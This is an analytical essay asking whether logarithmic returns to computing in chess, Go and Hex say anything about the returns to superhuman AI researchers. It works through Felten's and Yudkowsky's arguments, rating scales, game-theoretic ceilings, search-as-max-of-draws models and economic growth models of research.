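# Do Diminishing Returns in Games Predict Diminishing Returns to Superhuman Researchers?

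## The argument from chess and the objection to it

If AI systems become better researchers than any human, how much research speeds up will depend partly on how much an increase in researcher quality beyond the human range helps. Researcher quality here means how much progress a researcher makes from a given amount of time, computing and experiments. Chess programs passed the best human players decades ago, so writers on the future of AI have looked to games for evidence. Some conclude that superhuman researchers would add little, because programs for chess and Go have needed exponentially more computing for each steady gain in strength. Others reply that games have fixed rules and a best possible result, while there is no known limit to what research can discover.

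### Terms from tic-tac-toe and chess

Tic-tac-toe ends in a draw when both sides play perfectly, which means never making a move that worsens the result the position allows. The result of perfect play by both sides is called the game value. Many people learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly in childhood, and after that no opponent can beat them. They have reached a ceiling, the level above which no input can raise performance. Headroom, the distance between the best human performance and the ceiling, is zero in tic-tac-toe.

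Chess also has a game value, a win for one side or a draw, but there are far too many possible games to find it by checking them all. Players measure strength by results instead. On the Elo scale, the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score between them, counting a draw as half a point, and a lead of 100 points predicts 64%. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) puts the program Stockfish at 3547 in July 2021, 665 points above the highest rating any human has held, which predicts a score of about 98%. This figure is rough because engines earn their ratings mostly against each other, but there was clearly a good deal of room for improvement beyond the best human play.

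Programs get stronger partly by looking further ahead, which takes rapidly increasing amounts of computing. If each side had ten moves to choose from at every turn, a program would have to evaluate 10,000 positions to see four moves ahead and 1,000,000 to see six. Thompson and colleagues gathered records of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and found that a tenfold increase in computing was associated with a gain of 242 Elo points. In Go the figure was 246. These returns are logarithmic, meaning that each multiplication of computing by a fixed factor adds the same number of points, without a limit. Each further point therefore takes more computing than the last. Under saturation, those gains would instead shrink towards zero as performance neared a ceiling.

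Whether returns to computing power look logarithmic depends on the scale used to measure playing strength. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that Elo is the logarithm of Bradley–Terry strength. On the Bradley–Terry scale, a player of strength a has an expected score of a/(a+b) against a player of strength b. Ten times the computing power multiplies that strength by about four. The same progress in chess programs over time is a straight line in Elo and an exponential curve in Bradley–Terry strength.

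### Felten's argument

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good proposed that a machine able to surpass humans at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, which would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion. The term now covers any accelerating AI progress caused by AI systems improving their successors. Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, challenged the word "unquestionably" in January 2018, in the second of four posts on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy.

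He began with computing in general. Its power had grown roughly ten-billion-fold over several decades, but people had not become ten billion times happier or healthier, because turning computation into things they value is hard and each doubling helps less. His example from AI was chess. Over more than thirty years, both the hardware and the algorithms had improved exponentially, while the ratings of the best programs had risen in a nearly straight line. His argument depends on the assumption that designing better machines is like playing chess, so that exponential improvement in a machine's intelligence brings only linear improvement in its performance as a designer. The question is what happens to the feedback loop under that assumption.

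Felten modelled it by letting intelligence I grow at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, dI/dt = k log I. After time T, the solution grows like T log T. This can be checked for k = 1, since T log T grows at the rate log T + 1, its logarithm is log T + log log T, and log T dominates both when T is large. This growth is barely faster than linear. With k = 1 and natural logarithms, a machine that starts at I = 10 reaches 1,000 after about 171 units of time and 1,000,000 after about 78,600, which is about 460 times as long. Under exponential growth, reaching 1,000,000 would take only two and a half times as long as reaching 1,000.

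The arithmetic is correct, so the argument depends on whether the equation describes machine design. Felten said that nobody can know whether it does. He found it "very plausible", citing his background in complexity theory (the study of how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with its size), and he put the burden of proof on those who expect an explosion. More recent models leave the strength of the feedback open. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for instance, an explosion occurs only if the returns to research outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

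One gap between the chess record and Felten's equation is that the record relates computing to a *level* of play, while the equation describes a *rate* of improvement. This difference greatly changes the conclusion. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives an earlier version of the argument, the "intelligence fizzle", in which an AI invests an amount of work w in improving itself and gets back log(w). It reinvests that and reaches log(w + log(w)), and so on. If w is a million, the first return is about 13.8 and the second is only about 0.00001 higher, so improvement almost stops after the first step. In Felten's equation, the logarithm sets the speed of progress, so a machine that keeps working keeps improving forever. Logarithmic returns in chess are not enough alone to establish which equation applies to a self-improving AI, or whether either does.

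The other gap concerns which part of the history of chess corresponds to machine design. Designing chess programs looks much more like what Good had in mind than playing chess does. By Felten's own account, the performance of chess algorithms improved exponentially, and the people who improved them had ordinary human ability. In Yudkowsky's comparison, Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, had a rating of around 2,700 on 11.8 billion floating-point operations per second, while the later program Deep Rybka 3 had 3,202 on 2.4 billion. Thompson and colleagues attribute 88% of the variation in chess ratings to computing, but better algorithms and faster machines arrived in the same years, so a regression can easily attribute gains from one to the other. They themselves cite a study in which a modern program on a 1994 desktop processor would have played at Kasparov's level.

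This evidence undercuts the simple reading of chess as a case where design effort yields only linear results. It doesn't show that smarter designers would have improved the programs much faster. The designers' intelligence stayed roughly constant, and they had better computers to test on every year, so the record doesn't measure the returns to intelligence.

Felten made a different argument about chess in his next post, *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018). He forecast that ratings would flatten on any scale within a few years, because the best programs were approaching perfect play. The T log T curve does not include such a ceiling.

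### Bounded games and rich domains

Felten's fourth post, *Singularity Skepticism 4*, extended the idea of a ceiling to tasks scored by error rate, such as recognising faces. If a program's error rate halves at regular intervals, from 4% to 2% to 1%, each halving is worth half as much as the one before. Most of the benefit arrives soon after the program overtakes people, and the value of its answers then levels off at the value of always being right. Felten allowed that a better solution to one task might make other tasks easier, and that results would then be better than the model predicts.

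A reader's comment under that post objects that anyone who infers a limit to self-improvement has to explain how evidence from bounded problems bears on intelligence in general. The commenter saw no way to do this without arguing that the maximum attainable intelligence is itself meaningfully bounded. The fact that a face-recognition system cannot be more than 100% accurate doesn't imply a comparable limit for "finding things out".

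Writers on AI safety call a domain rich, relative to our own intelligence, when it meets two conditions. Its space of strategies is too large and irregular for us to search for all the best ones, and we don't know enough about how it works to rule out with certainty that some goal is attainable. Tic-tac-toe on paper meets neither condition. Chess as a set of rules meets only the first, since the rules guarantee that no strategy beats a perfect defender in a drawn position. Go also meets only the first. Tic-tac-toe between real people is richer than Go, because a player can distract the opponent, offer a bribe or redraw the board. The human brain, the internet and the physical world as a whole are richer still.

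Research is at the rich end of the range, which is a good reason to doubt that we can infer its ceiling, if it has one, from a board game. But richness supports a weaker conclusion than people sometimes want. It describes only what *we* can rule out, so the ceiling could still be far away, nearby or absent. Some research goals also have limits that we can calculate from physics, such as the efficiency of a heat engine.

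Yudkowsky made a stronger and more positive claim in 2013, that there is "great visible headroom" above human intelligence. He argued mostly from how badly human brains are suited to their modern work. People play chess with a visual system that evolved to spot predators, and invent algorithms with brains adapted largely to outwitting other people. Most cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. He saw no reason why building minds should suddenly become harder just past the human level. This is fair evidence that better minds are possible, but it is little evidence of how much more they would discover.

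He treats chess more even-handedly than one might expect from an advocate of the explosion. He put it first in a list of about a dozen possibly relevant facts and said, much as Felten later would, that exponentially more computing yields linear gains in search depth and apparently in Elo. He also listed Intel, which spent exponentially more on research and got exponentially better chips. He concluded that there is no "single grand law" of returns to cognitive investment, and that one should model what causes each curve before applying it to AI. That seems right, and it counts equally against choosing chip-making or chess as the precedent.

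### Who else argues from chess

Few people have made the argument under their own names. Yudkowsky wrote that he was fairly sure he had heard the argument from exponential hardware several times, but he had kept no references. He also knew of nobody who had defended the fizzle seriously and at length. He suspected a selection effect, since people who expect nothing interesting to happen seldom write papers about it.

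The clearest later proponent is the philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He infers from Thompson and colleagues' results on chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing behind it. He says that exponential growth in computing has brought linear gains at best on almost any metric, and he invites his opponents to produce a better metric.

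The choice of scale partly explains why returns appear to diminish. Elo is logarithmic by construction. Thompson and colleagues scored protein folding from 0 to 100 and oil exploration by the share of successful wells, neither of which can rise exponentially for long, and forecast error cannot fall below zero. Ord mentions one candidate for the missing metric, the time horizon used by the evaluation group METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete by how long those tasks take people. It has grown exponentially in recent years, but Ord warns that even an infinite time horizon would mean only perfect reliability on one kind of task, so it hardly settles the question either. Games are also a small part of Thorstad's case. He gives four other reasons for doubt that don't depend on chess, including that good ideas become harder to find.

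Ramez Naam, a technology writer, made a related argument from computational complexity, using computational chemistry rather than games as his example. He reasoned that if the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as intelligent as its makers could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes this argument and objects that the AI could simply copy itself to produce an equally intelligent successor.

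A commenter on the forum post *Why I'm Sceptical of Foom* suspected that the world's best chess player might be closer in Elo to an unlimited intelligence than to an average person, but thought this probably would not hold in real-world domains. By contrast, *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) maintains that games make extra intelligence look more useful than it would be in open-ended work.

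### Four claims that can come apart

The dispute runs together four claims, each of which could be true while others are false:

- Returns in games are logarithmic.
- Returns in games stop at a ceiling.
- Returns to better researchers are logarithmic as well.
- Returns to better researchers also stop at a ceiling.

Felten's T log T result relies only on the logarithmic claims, so it would be unaffected if chess had no best possible play. The objection from rich domains applies only to ceilings. A game that never ended and offered ten moves at every turn would have no final result to perfect, but seeing one move further ahead would still take ten times as much computation. So someone could accept that the real world is open-ended and still believe that superhuman researchers would make slow progress in it.

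A ceiling on research would not rule out an intelligence explosion either. Ord expects any explosion to level off eventually, whether at the limits of intelligence itself or much earlier, at the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or training data. Growth could still be explosive before then if the plateau were many orders of magnitude above the starting point. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a similar point in a comment under Felten's first post, *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*. He noted that human population growth rose from about 0.001% a year to 1%. Growth rates cannot keep rising forever, he wrote, but what matters is whether they can reach 10% or 100% a year before levelling off.

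## What wins, draws and ratings can measure

The claim that chess has a ceiling follows from the rules and doesn't depend on any measurement of chess programs. It is less clear how far away the ceiling could be, or what it means for ratings, which come from results between particular players.

### Why a finite game has a value

*A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (Apt and Simon, 2022) describes the class of games that includes chess. Players take turns choosing from finitely many moves, everyone knows all the earlier moves, and every game ends. *An Information Theoretic Analysis of Decision in Computer Chess* (2011) points out that chess games always end because the rules make a game a draw when a position occurs for the third time or after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

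To find the value of such a game, one can work backwards. When the game is over, the result is known. One step earlier are positions in which every legal move ends the game, and there the player to move simply picks the best result on offer. Those positions now have a value too, so the same reasoning applies to the positions one step before them, and eventually to the start. *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024) writes the rule as

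V(p) = max over moves m of −V(p·m),

where p·m is the position after move m, and a finished game has the value that the rules assign to it. With +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, V(p) is the best result that the player to move can guarantee. The minus sign is there because one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose White has two moves. After one of them Black can choose between drawing and losing, and after the other Black can only lose. The first is worth 0 to White and the second +1, so White's position is a win.

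Game theorists name this result after Ernst Zermelo, a German mathematician who published a paper on chess in 1913. Schwalbe and Walker (1997) translated the paper in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* and found that he had not used the backward argument, which game theorists usually credit to him as well. He asked instead whether White could force a win from a given position and, if not, whether White could postpone a loss forever, which he counted as a draw. If White could do neither, Black could force a win. The earliest backward proof Schwalbe and Walker could find was by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in 1944.

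Zermelo was more interested in how long a forced win could take. He argued that it never takes more moves than there are positions, since a winner who reached the same position twice could have played the first time as he did the second. Dénes König objected that this assumes the loser also replies the same way both times. László Kalmár soon repaired the argument for games with infinitely many positions and infinitely many moves at each turn. Even in those games, each position is either a win for one side or a draw.

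Under Kalmár's version, chess on an infinite board would still have a game value, because no result scores higher than a win. This is relevant to the objection that chess has a ceiling only because it is a small, closed world.

### What the value leaves out

Zermelo noted that nobody knew whether the starting position of chess was a win for either side. He thought chess would "lose the character of a game" if anyone found out. The question was still open in September 2026, when *Chess Website Humiliates Elon Musk on X* (Gomez, 2026) reported on a public quarrel over whether computers would ever settle it.

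We can even know who should win a game without knowing how. In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect their own two opposite sides. When the board is full, exactly one player has succeeded, so there are no draws. John Nash proved around 1949 that the first player can always win. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that strategy as if the extra stone weren't there. An extra stone never hurts in Hex, so both players would win, which is impossible. The proof doesn't identify any good moves. By 2013 researchers had worked out who wins after every opening move on boards up to 9×9, but people usually play on 11×11.

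*Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) calls a game ultra-weakly solved when we know the result of perfect play from the starting position but not a strategy that achieves it, as in Hex. A game is weakly solved when we also know such a strategy, and strongly solved when we know the result of perfect play from every position that can arise. Takizawa weakly solved Othello and found that it is a draw. The game has about 10^28 positions, but the search examined far fewer of them than earlier research had predicted it would need to.

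The number of positions in a game is a poor guide to the effort needed to solve it. *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013) proves that chess on a 5×5 board is a draw, and a person can check the whole proof. According to the paper, checkers is about the same size and difficulty, but solving it took hundreds of computers more than a decade, and no person could check the solution by eye. Zermelo's theorem applies equally to both games and to tic-tac-toe, so it doesn't show whether the best human players are close to perfect play, or how much computing a program would need to get there.

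### From results to ratings

A rating system starts from scores. If players A and B have Elo ratings R_A and R_B, A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

With Bradley–Terry strengths a and b, the same score is a/(a + b). Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, connect Elo ratings to these strengths by setting each rating equal to 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the player's strength. The power of ten in the Elo formula is then b/a, so the formula becomes 1/(1 + b/a), which equals a/(a + b). Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, describe an interpretation from Ord in which each player holds as many lottery tickets as their strength, one ticket is drawn at random from the whole pool, and its holder wins the game.

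| Lead in Elo | Ratio of strengths | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.2 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 | 91% |
| 800 | 100 | 99% |
| 1,600 | 10,000 | 99.99% |

Felten estimated that the best chess programs have historically gained about 50 rating points a year. That multiplies their strength by 1.33 each year and doubles it about every 2.4 years. At that rate, they gain 1,500 points over thirty years, which multiplies their strength by about 5,600.

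The same conversion works for computing power. If each tenfold increase in computing power adds c points, strength follows a power law with exponent c/400. Thompson and colleagues found 242 points for chess, which gives an exponent of about 0.6, so doubling computing power multiplies strength by about 1.5.

Unlike both scales, the expected score in the last column levels off as the lead grows. Once a program leads an opponent by 800 points, another 800 can add less than one percentage point to its expected score. Someone who watched only its results against human champions would conclude that progress had stopped.

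### Is one scale more natural?

Readers of Felten's earlier posts had objected that linear growth in Elo was really exponential growth in quality. Felten accepted the mathematics in his third post on the Princeton CITP blog, where he named the exponential version of the scale ExpElo and agreed that its predictions are identical to Elo's. He wrote that any measure that grows linearly can be rescaled to grow exponentially, and vice versa, so the question is which measure best captures what people mean by skill. He chose Elo because chess officials had adopted it long before the debate about AI, and because the US Chess Federation sorts players into 200-point classes.

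This defence is fairly weak. Classes of equal width in Elo are convenient for arranging fair contests, because a player near the top of any class has about the same advantage over one near the bottom. That doesn't show that moving up a class is worth the same amount everywhere or takes the same amount of intelligence.

Sami Liedes, commenting under the Princeton CITP post, argued that we can only rank players by ability, and that any number attached to that ranking is arbitrary, so its growth rate is no evidence of a general trend. Felten replied that this was "arguably correct for chess" but that many other tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the error rate in recognising images.

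Liedes was right about growth rates but went too far in saying that only the order is real. If A scores 64% against B, and B scores 64% against C, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that A will score 76% against C. The order of the three players doesn't imply that score, and a match between A and C could show it to be wrong. Ratings therefore contain information about results beyond the players' order. But results give no reason to prefer Elo to ExpElo, because the two predict the same scores.

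One can describe chess progress without choosing a rating scale. If a tenfold increase in computing brings 242 Elo points, a program needs about 2.6 times its opponent's computing to score 64% against it, and a third program needs 2.6 times as much again to score 64% against the second. This is the part of Felten's evidence that doesn't depend on his choice of Elo. Whether the returns are poor depends on how much each of these improvements is worth, which chess results can't measure.

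### How far a player can be from perfection

Felten's argument for a ceiling on ratings works on both scales. Suppose a player departs from perfect play on 1% of moves, and each side makes fifty moves per game. The player then makes one error every two games on average, so Felten took half the games to be free of errors. If perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, the player draws those games even against a perfect opponent. In the worst case the player loses all the others and still scores 25%. Under the Elo formula, a score of 25% means a rating deficit of 400 × log10(0.75/0.25), or 191 points, which Felten rounded up to 200.

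If each move carries an independent 1% risk of error, the chance of playing fifty moves without one is 0.99^50, or 0.605. The player then scores at least 30% and is at most about 145 points below perfect play. Felten's figure is more conservative because it doesn't assume that errors are independent. It relies only on the average of half an error per game, which means that at most half the games can contain an error.

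The bound on the deficit doesn't require chess to be a draw, either. If White can force a win, then against a perfect opponent the player would lose every game as Black and win at least the 60.5% of games as White that are error-free, so the average score would again be at least 30%.

The result is quite sensitive to the error rate. The same calculation gives a maximum deficit of about 560 points if the player errs on 5% of moves, and only 17 points if the player errs on 0.1%. The error rate also has to be the player's rate against a perfect opponent. If such an opponent steered games into harder positions, a rate estimated from ordinary games would be too low, and the true deficit could be larger than the calculated maximum.

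The calculation shows that a player who rarely makes mistakes must have a rating close to the ceiling. Removing the last mistakes could still take an enormous amount of computing.

### Growing budgets, with and without a ceiling

Suppose the computing power available to one AI developer doubles every year, while a richer rival's quadruples. Fogelson and colleagues work out when the performance gap between two such developers disappears in the long run. They consider any performance measure that changes smoothly and never falls as computing power increases.

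If the measure has an upper bound, both developers' scores rise towards the same limit, so the gap between them must eventually shrink to zero. This may take a long time, and the gap typically widens first.

For a measure with no upper bound, the gap vanishes if and only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C, where C is the amount of computing. This means that the measure divided by log log C goes to zero as C grows. The theorem assumes that the slope of the measure against log log C eventually only rises or only falls.

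The two developers above illustrate the three cases:

- If performance is log C, the gap grows by log 2 every year without end.
- If performance is log log C, the gap settles at a constant, log 2, because one developer's log C ends up twice the other's.
- If performance is the square root of log log C, the gap shrinks to zero, although performance itself has no limit.

Logarithmic growth is therefore far from saturation. At 242 Elo points for each tenfold increase in computing, the richer developer's lead would widen by about 73 points every year for as long as the trend held, and the poorer developer's score in matches between them would fall towards zero. But both would soon win nearly every game against human champions, and Fogelson and colleagues note that any cheap smartphone can already beat the world's best players. The same data can thus support a prediction of convergence, based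 on results against humans, or of permanent inequality, based on Elo. Fogelson and colleagues find the same split between error rates and task lengths as measures of AI progress.

These theorems assume that we already know how the measure depends on the amount of computing. Fitting a straight line to past ratings doesn't show that the trend will continue, and in a finite game it can't continue forever.

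### Strength in games without draws

Fogelson and colleagues suggest that in a game without draws, a player's Bradley–Terry strength could increase without limit against a fixed opponent. The player's expected score cannot pass 100%, but strength can keep growing as the score gets closer to it.

In a finite game, even a perfect player has finite strength when measured against an opponent who gives every legal move some fixed, nonzero probability, for example by choosing at random. This opponent will occasionally play a whole game perfectly. If the players take both sides equally often, the opponent will have the winning side in some of those games, and the perfect player will lose them. The perfect player's expected score is therefore below 100% by a fixed amount, which corresponds to a finite strength.

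Connect Four illustrates the size of this bound. Neumann and Gros list at most seven moves per turn and at most 42 turns, so the first player makes at most 21 moves. The first player can force a win, so a random player who moves first has at least a 1 in 7^21 chance, or about 1 in 5.6 × 10^17, of choosing a winning move every turn. Since the random player moves first in half the games, its expected score against a perfect player is at least one point per 1.1 × 10^18 games or so. The perfect player can therefore lead by at most about 7,200 Elo points.

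Hex has no draws, and its bound is much higher. On an 11×11 board, the first player has 121 cells to choose from, then 119, then 117 and so on. A random first player finds a winning line at least once in about 8 × 10^100 games, which limits the perfect player's lead to about 40,500 points. The real lead must be far smaller, because there is usually more than one winning move. On the boards researchers have solved, at least half of the opening moves usually win. But the argument doesn't prove a bound lower than 40,500. At chess's rate of 242 points for each tenfold increase in computing, gaining 40,500 points would take 167 such increases.

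So the suggestion is wrong about the limit, but it could be right for any amount of computing power people will ever have. Banning draws doesn't remove the ceiling, since two perfect Hex players who alternate sides also score 50% each.

The conditions on the opponent and on the sides matter. If an opponent always falls for the same trap, a player with no general skill could memorise the winning line and score 100%, which corresponds to an infinite rating lead. A perfect Connect Four player who always moves first would also score 100%. In both cases, the unlimited rating reflects the choice of test.

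Ratings partly reflect a player's skill at provoking mistakes, which the definition of perfect play leaves out. Takizawa's Othello program never loses from the starting position, but a player could do the same and still draw with a beginner by passing up chances to pose difficult problems. Two perfect players could therefore have different ratings in the same pool of fallible opponents. Zermelo's theorem limits only what a player can achieve against perfect defence.

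### Handicaps and margins

Handicaps in Go can measure large differences in skill that don't show up in the results of even games. The weaker player starts with extra stones on the board, and among amateurs one stone makes up for roughly one rank. Suppose two programs beat a professional in every even game. Those results don't show which program is stronger, but one might still win half its games after giving the professional two stones, while the other could give three. Handicaps also reduce the number of games needed. A player 1,600 rating points behind wins about one in 10,000 even games, so measuring the difference that way would take tens of thousands of games. A suitable handicap makes the contest close, so far fewer are enough.

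Margins can also separate results that wins and losses treat as equal. In Othello, the margin is the difference between the two players' disc counts at the end, but a win by two discs counts the same as a win by forty. However, *Semi-Strongly solved* points out that scoring by margin defines a different game, which may have different best moves. A player who cares only about winning should give up ten discs to make a narrow win certain, even if that lowers the expected margin. So a program trained only to win can win by smaller margins than it could if it tried to maximize them.

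The backward rule also works for margins, with a number of discs in place of +1, 0 or −1. Margins and handicaps can show improvement long after a player has begun to win every game, but they have limits too. In Othello the margin can't exceed 64 discs, and in Go even a perfect player would lose if it gave a large enough handicap.

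## One model of search scored as a game and as research

Andy Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained programs to play Hex and found that a program with twice as much compute as its opponent won roughly two thirds of the games. A simple model gives the same figure. Each player draws one random number for each unit of compute it has, and the player with the highest number wins. Jones credits the model to Paul Christiano and suggests that each program may in effect have a pool of strategies proportional to its compute, with the better strategy winning. Because the model is so simple, we can change only what counts as success, from winning games to making discoveries, and see which conclusions still hold.

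### The odds of drawing the highest number

Suppose one player draws 1,000 numbers and the other draws 2,000, all independently from the same continuous distribution, so there are no ties. Each of the 3,000 numbers is equally likely to be the highest, so the second player, who holds 2,000 of them, wins two thirds of the time. In general, a player with k times as many draws as the opponent wins k/(k+1) of the games.

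This is the Bradley–Terry formula with the number of draws as the player's strength, or Ord's lottery with each draw as a ticket. Doubling the draws adds 400 × log10(2), or about 120 Elo points, and a tenfold increase adds 400, however many draws the players already have. Ratings in this game therefore grow logarithmically with the number of draws, without limit. Chess programs gained only 242 points from ten times the computing, which the model can match if ten times the computing yields about four times as many independent draws. That assumption fits the result but doesn't explain it, and Andy Jones thought that even the model's match with Hex might be luck.

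The proof doesn't use the shape of the distribution. Cubing every number would change the gaps between the numbers, but every game would have the same winner. Game results therefore can't measure how much better the best of 2,000 draws is than the best of 1,000.

### Paying the searcher the number itself

A failed research project usually loses little more than the time and money spent on it, while a successful one can be useful for decades. Wei, in *AI research is a max-performance domain*, argues that an AI researcher can have tens of failed projects a year and still succeed by producing a seminal work every few years. He thinks a career should be judged by its best five works, not the average. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, apply the same idea to automated search. A program looking for a new record needs only one excellent solution, so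 they train their model with an objective that favours its highest rewards over its average reward. *CURIO* (2026) uses a similar objective and warns that favouring high rewards too strongly can leave too little exploration of promising directions that look poor at first.

Suppose, then, that the searcher receives the highest number drawn, instead of a point for beating someone else's. The shape of the distribution now matters a great deal. Consider three cases:

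- In a uniform distribution, every number between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The expected highest of n draws is n/(n+1).
- In an exponential distribution with mean 1, the chance that a draw exceeds x is e^−x. The expected highest of n draws is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, which is close to ln n + 0.58.
- In a Pareto distribution with exponent 2, the chance that a draw exceeds x is 1/x², for any x above 1. The expected highest of n draws is close to √(πn).

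The Pareto distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are common enough for a few results to make up much of the total.

| Draws | Uniform | Exponential | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.9990 | 7.49 | 56 |
| 2,000 | 0.9995 | 8.18 | 79 |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 | 9.79 | 177 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999999 | 14.39 | 1,772 |

Doubling the draws from 1,000 to 2,000 adds almost nothing in the uniform case. In the exponential case it adds 0.69, and each later doubling adds the same amount. In the Pareto case each doubling multiplies the result by about 1.41. The returns are flat, logarithmic and power-law respectively, but in all three cases the player with twice the draws wins two thirds of the games.

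The three columns can describe the same search, with different values assigned to what it finds. Replacing a uniform draw u with −ln(1−u) gives an exponential draw, and replacing it with 1/√(1−u) gives a Pareto draw, so a draw of 0.999 becomes 6.9 or 31.6. Unlike chess ratings, research results often come in units that people already care about, such as the running time of a program or the number of patients who recover. We then have to measure how much the best of 2,000 ideas improves on the best of 1,000 in those units, because we can't infer it from Elo.

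The highest number may also be the wrong way to model play in a game. Wei contrasts research with the work of a soccer defender, who can lose a match with a single mistake. Chess is often like that too, since one blunder can undo forty good moves. Some research is also like this, because a proof fails if any step fails, but a mathematician can usually check and repair a proof before anyone else relies on it.

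### Adding a perfect strategy

The assumption that no two numbers are equal cannot hold in a finite game, because such a game has finitely many strategies and therefore a best one. Suppose each draw has a 0.001 probability of being a perfect strategy, which beats every imperfect strategy and ties with another perfect one. A player with 1,000 draws finds one 63% of the time (1 − 0.999^1000 = 0.632), and a player with 2,000 draws finds one 86% of the time.

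| Draws | Both find perfect play | Score of the player with more draws | Value of doubling in Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 against 200 | 2% | 66.7% | 120 |
| 1,000 against 2,000 | 55% | 62.5% | 88 |
| 5,000 against 10,000 | 99.3% | 50.3% | 2 |

In the last row, the players have reached the ceiling. Both have found the best strategy, so nearly every game is a tie and more draws can't help. The same ceiling exists in the first row, but it has no visible effect on the results. Someone who measured the value of doubling at 100 draws, and perhaps at several smaller numbers, would find 120 points each time and no sign that this gain would end within a fiftyfold increase in draws.

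The uniform distribution also has an upper limit, since no draw can exceed 1, yet doubling the draws always wins two thirds of the games, because 0.9995 beats 0.9990 just as 79 beats 56. A rating can therefore keep rising long after there is almost no value left to gain. So evidence from games could overstate the returns to superhuman researchers as well as understate them.

Some research problems seem to have ceilings of this kind. AI developers often test their systems on packing 26 circles into a square of side 1 so that the sum of the radii is as large as possible. In the comparison by Yuksekgonul and colleagues, three separate systems reached the same total to six decimal places, 2.635983. We would expect such a tie if they had all found the best packing, but it doesn't prove that they did. In another problem, which Paul Erdős posed in 1955, the task is to lower an upper bound on a certain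 constant, and mathematicians have proved that the constant is at least 0.379005. The best human result was 0.380927, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues reached 0.380876. They covered less than 3% of the distance to the lower limit, although the true constant may lie well above it. Research as a whole can still be open-ended if there are always new problems to move on to, even when the individual problems are as bounded as Hex.

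### Three families of maxima

Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and minima, explains why these three distributions are useful examples. The highest of n independent draws from the same distribution can be rescaled by subtracting one constant and dividing by another, where both constants depend only on n. If the result settles into a non-trivial distribution as n grows, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Pareto draws lead to the Fréchet family, exponential draws to the Gumbel family, and uniform draws to the reversed Weibull family, whose distributions have an upper limit.

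The Gumbel family is so broad that knowing a distribution belongs to it isn't enough to know the returns. Charles Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, shows that the highest of K draws grows like the square root of log K for a normal distribution, but only like log log K for the Gompertz distribution, which demographers use for lifespans. The lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of each draw is normally distributed, also belongs to the Gumbel family but behaves much more like a heavy-tailed distribution. Going from 1,000 draws to 1,000,000 raises the median best result about fivefold for a standard lognormal, compared with 32-fold for the Pareto distribution above and less than twofold for the exponential.

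Charles Jones also proves a theorem that holds for any continuous distribution. As K grows, the distribution of K times the chance that one more draw would beat the best so far approaches an exponential distribution with mean 1. So after a million draws, the chance that the next one sets a record is around one in a million, whether the tail is thin or heavy. Doubling a long search brings 0.69 new records on average in every column of the first table. The frequency of records, like the frequency of wins, is the same for all distributions, but the size of records varies, and economists have had to make assumptions about it.

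### Economic models of research as search

Kortum's *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997) tries to explain why American research employment increased sixfold in four decades while patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant. An earlier version, *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (1994), gives the assumptions in detail. Ideas come to researchers at random, and the quality of each idea is drawn from a fixed distribution. An idea earns a patent only if it sets a record by being better than every earlier patent on the same product.

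Records become rarer as draws accumulate, so a constant flow of patents requires exponentially growing research. For productivity to grow at a constant rate as well, each new patent must raise it by the same percentage on average. Kortum proves that the distribution ideas are drawn from must then have a Pareto tail. If the number of draws grows at rate g and the Pareto exponent is β, productivity grows at rate g/β, so 4% annual growth in draws gives 2% growth in productivity when β is 2. Draws from an exponential distribution would give only linear growth in productivity, much as Felten expected for self-improving machines. Kortum left out any effect of past discoveries on the ideas researchers draw later for simplicity, not because he thought the effect was unimportant.

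*Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) builds its model around that effect. In the model, new ideas are combinations of old ones, much as an agricultural research station crosses existing plant varieties to breed better ones. Combinations multiply so quickly that the supply of potential ideas soon stops limiting growth, and the limit eventually becomes the capacity to process them into a usable form.

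Charles Jones combined the two models. In his version, N ingredients make 2^N possible recipes, since each recipe either includes an ingredient or leaves it out, and the quality of each recipe is an independent draw. If quality follows the exponential distribution, the best recipe has an expected quality of 7.5 with 10 ingredients (1,024 recipes), 14.4 with 20 (about a million recipes) and 28.3 with 40. Doubling the ingredients roughly doubles that quality. So if the number of ingredients grows exponentially, productivity does too, even without a heavy tail in the distribution of quality.

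A chess program uses computing for every position it examines, so if returns to positions are logarithmic, returns to computing are too. In Charles Jones's model, each new ingredient doubles the number of draws, or recipes, so logarithmic returns to draws become linear returns to ingredients. Two people who agree that returns are logarithmic could still disagree sharply about how productive a better researcher would be, if one thinks extra effort adds recipes and the other thinks it adds ingredients.

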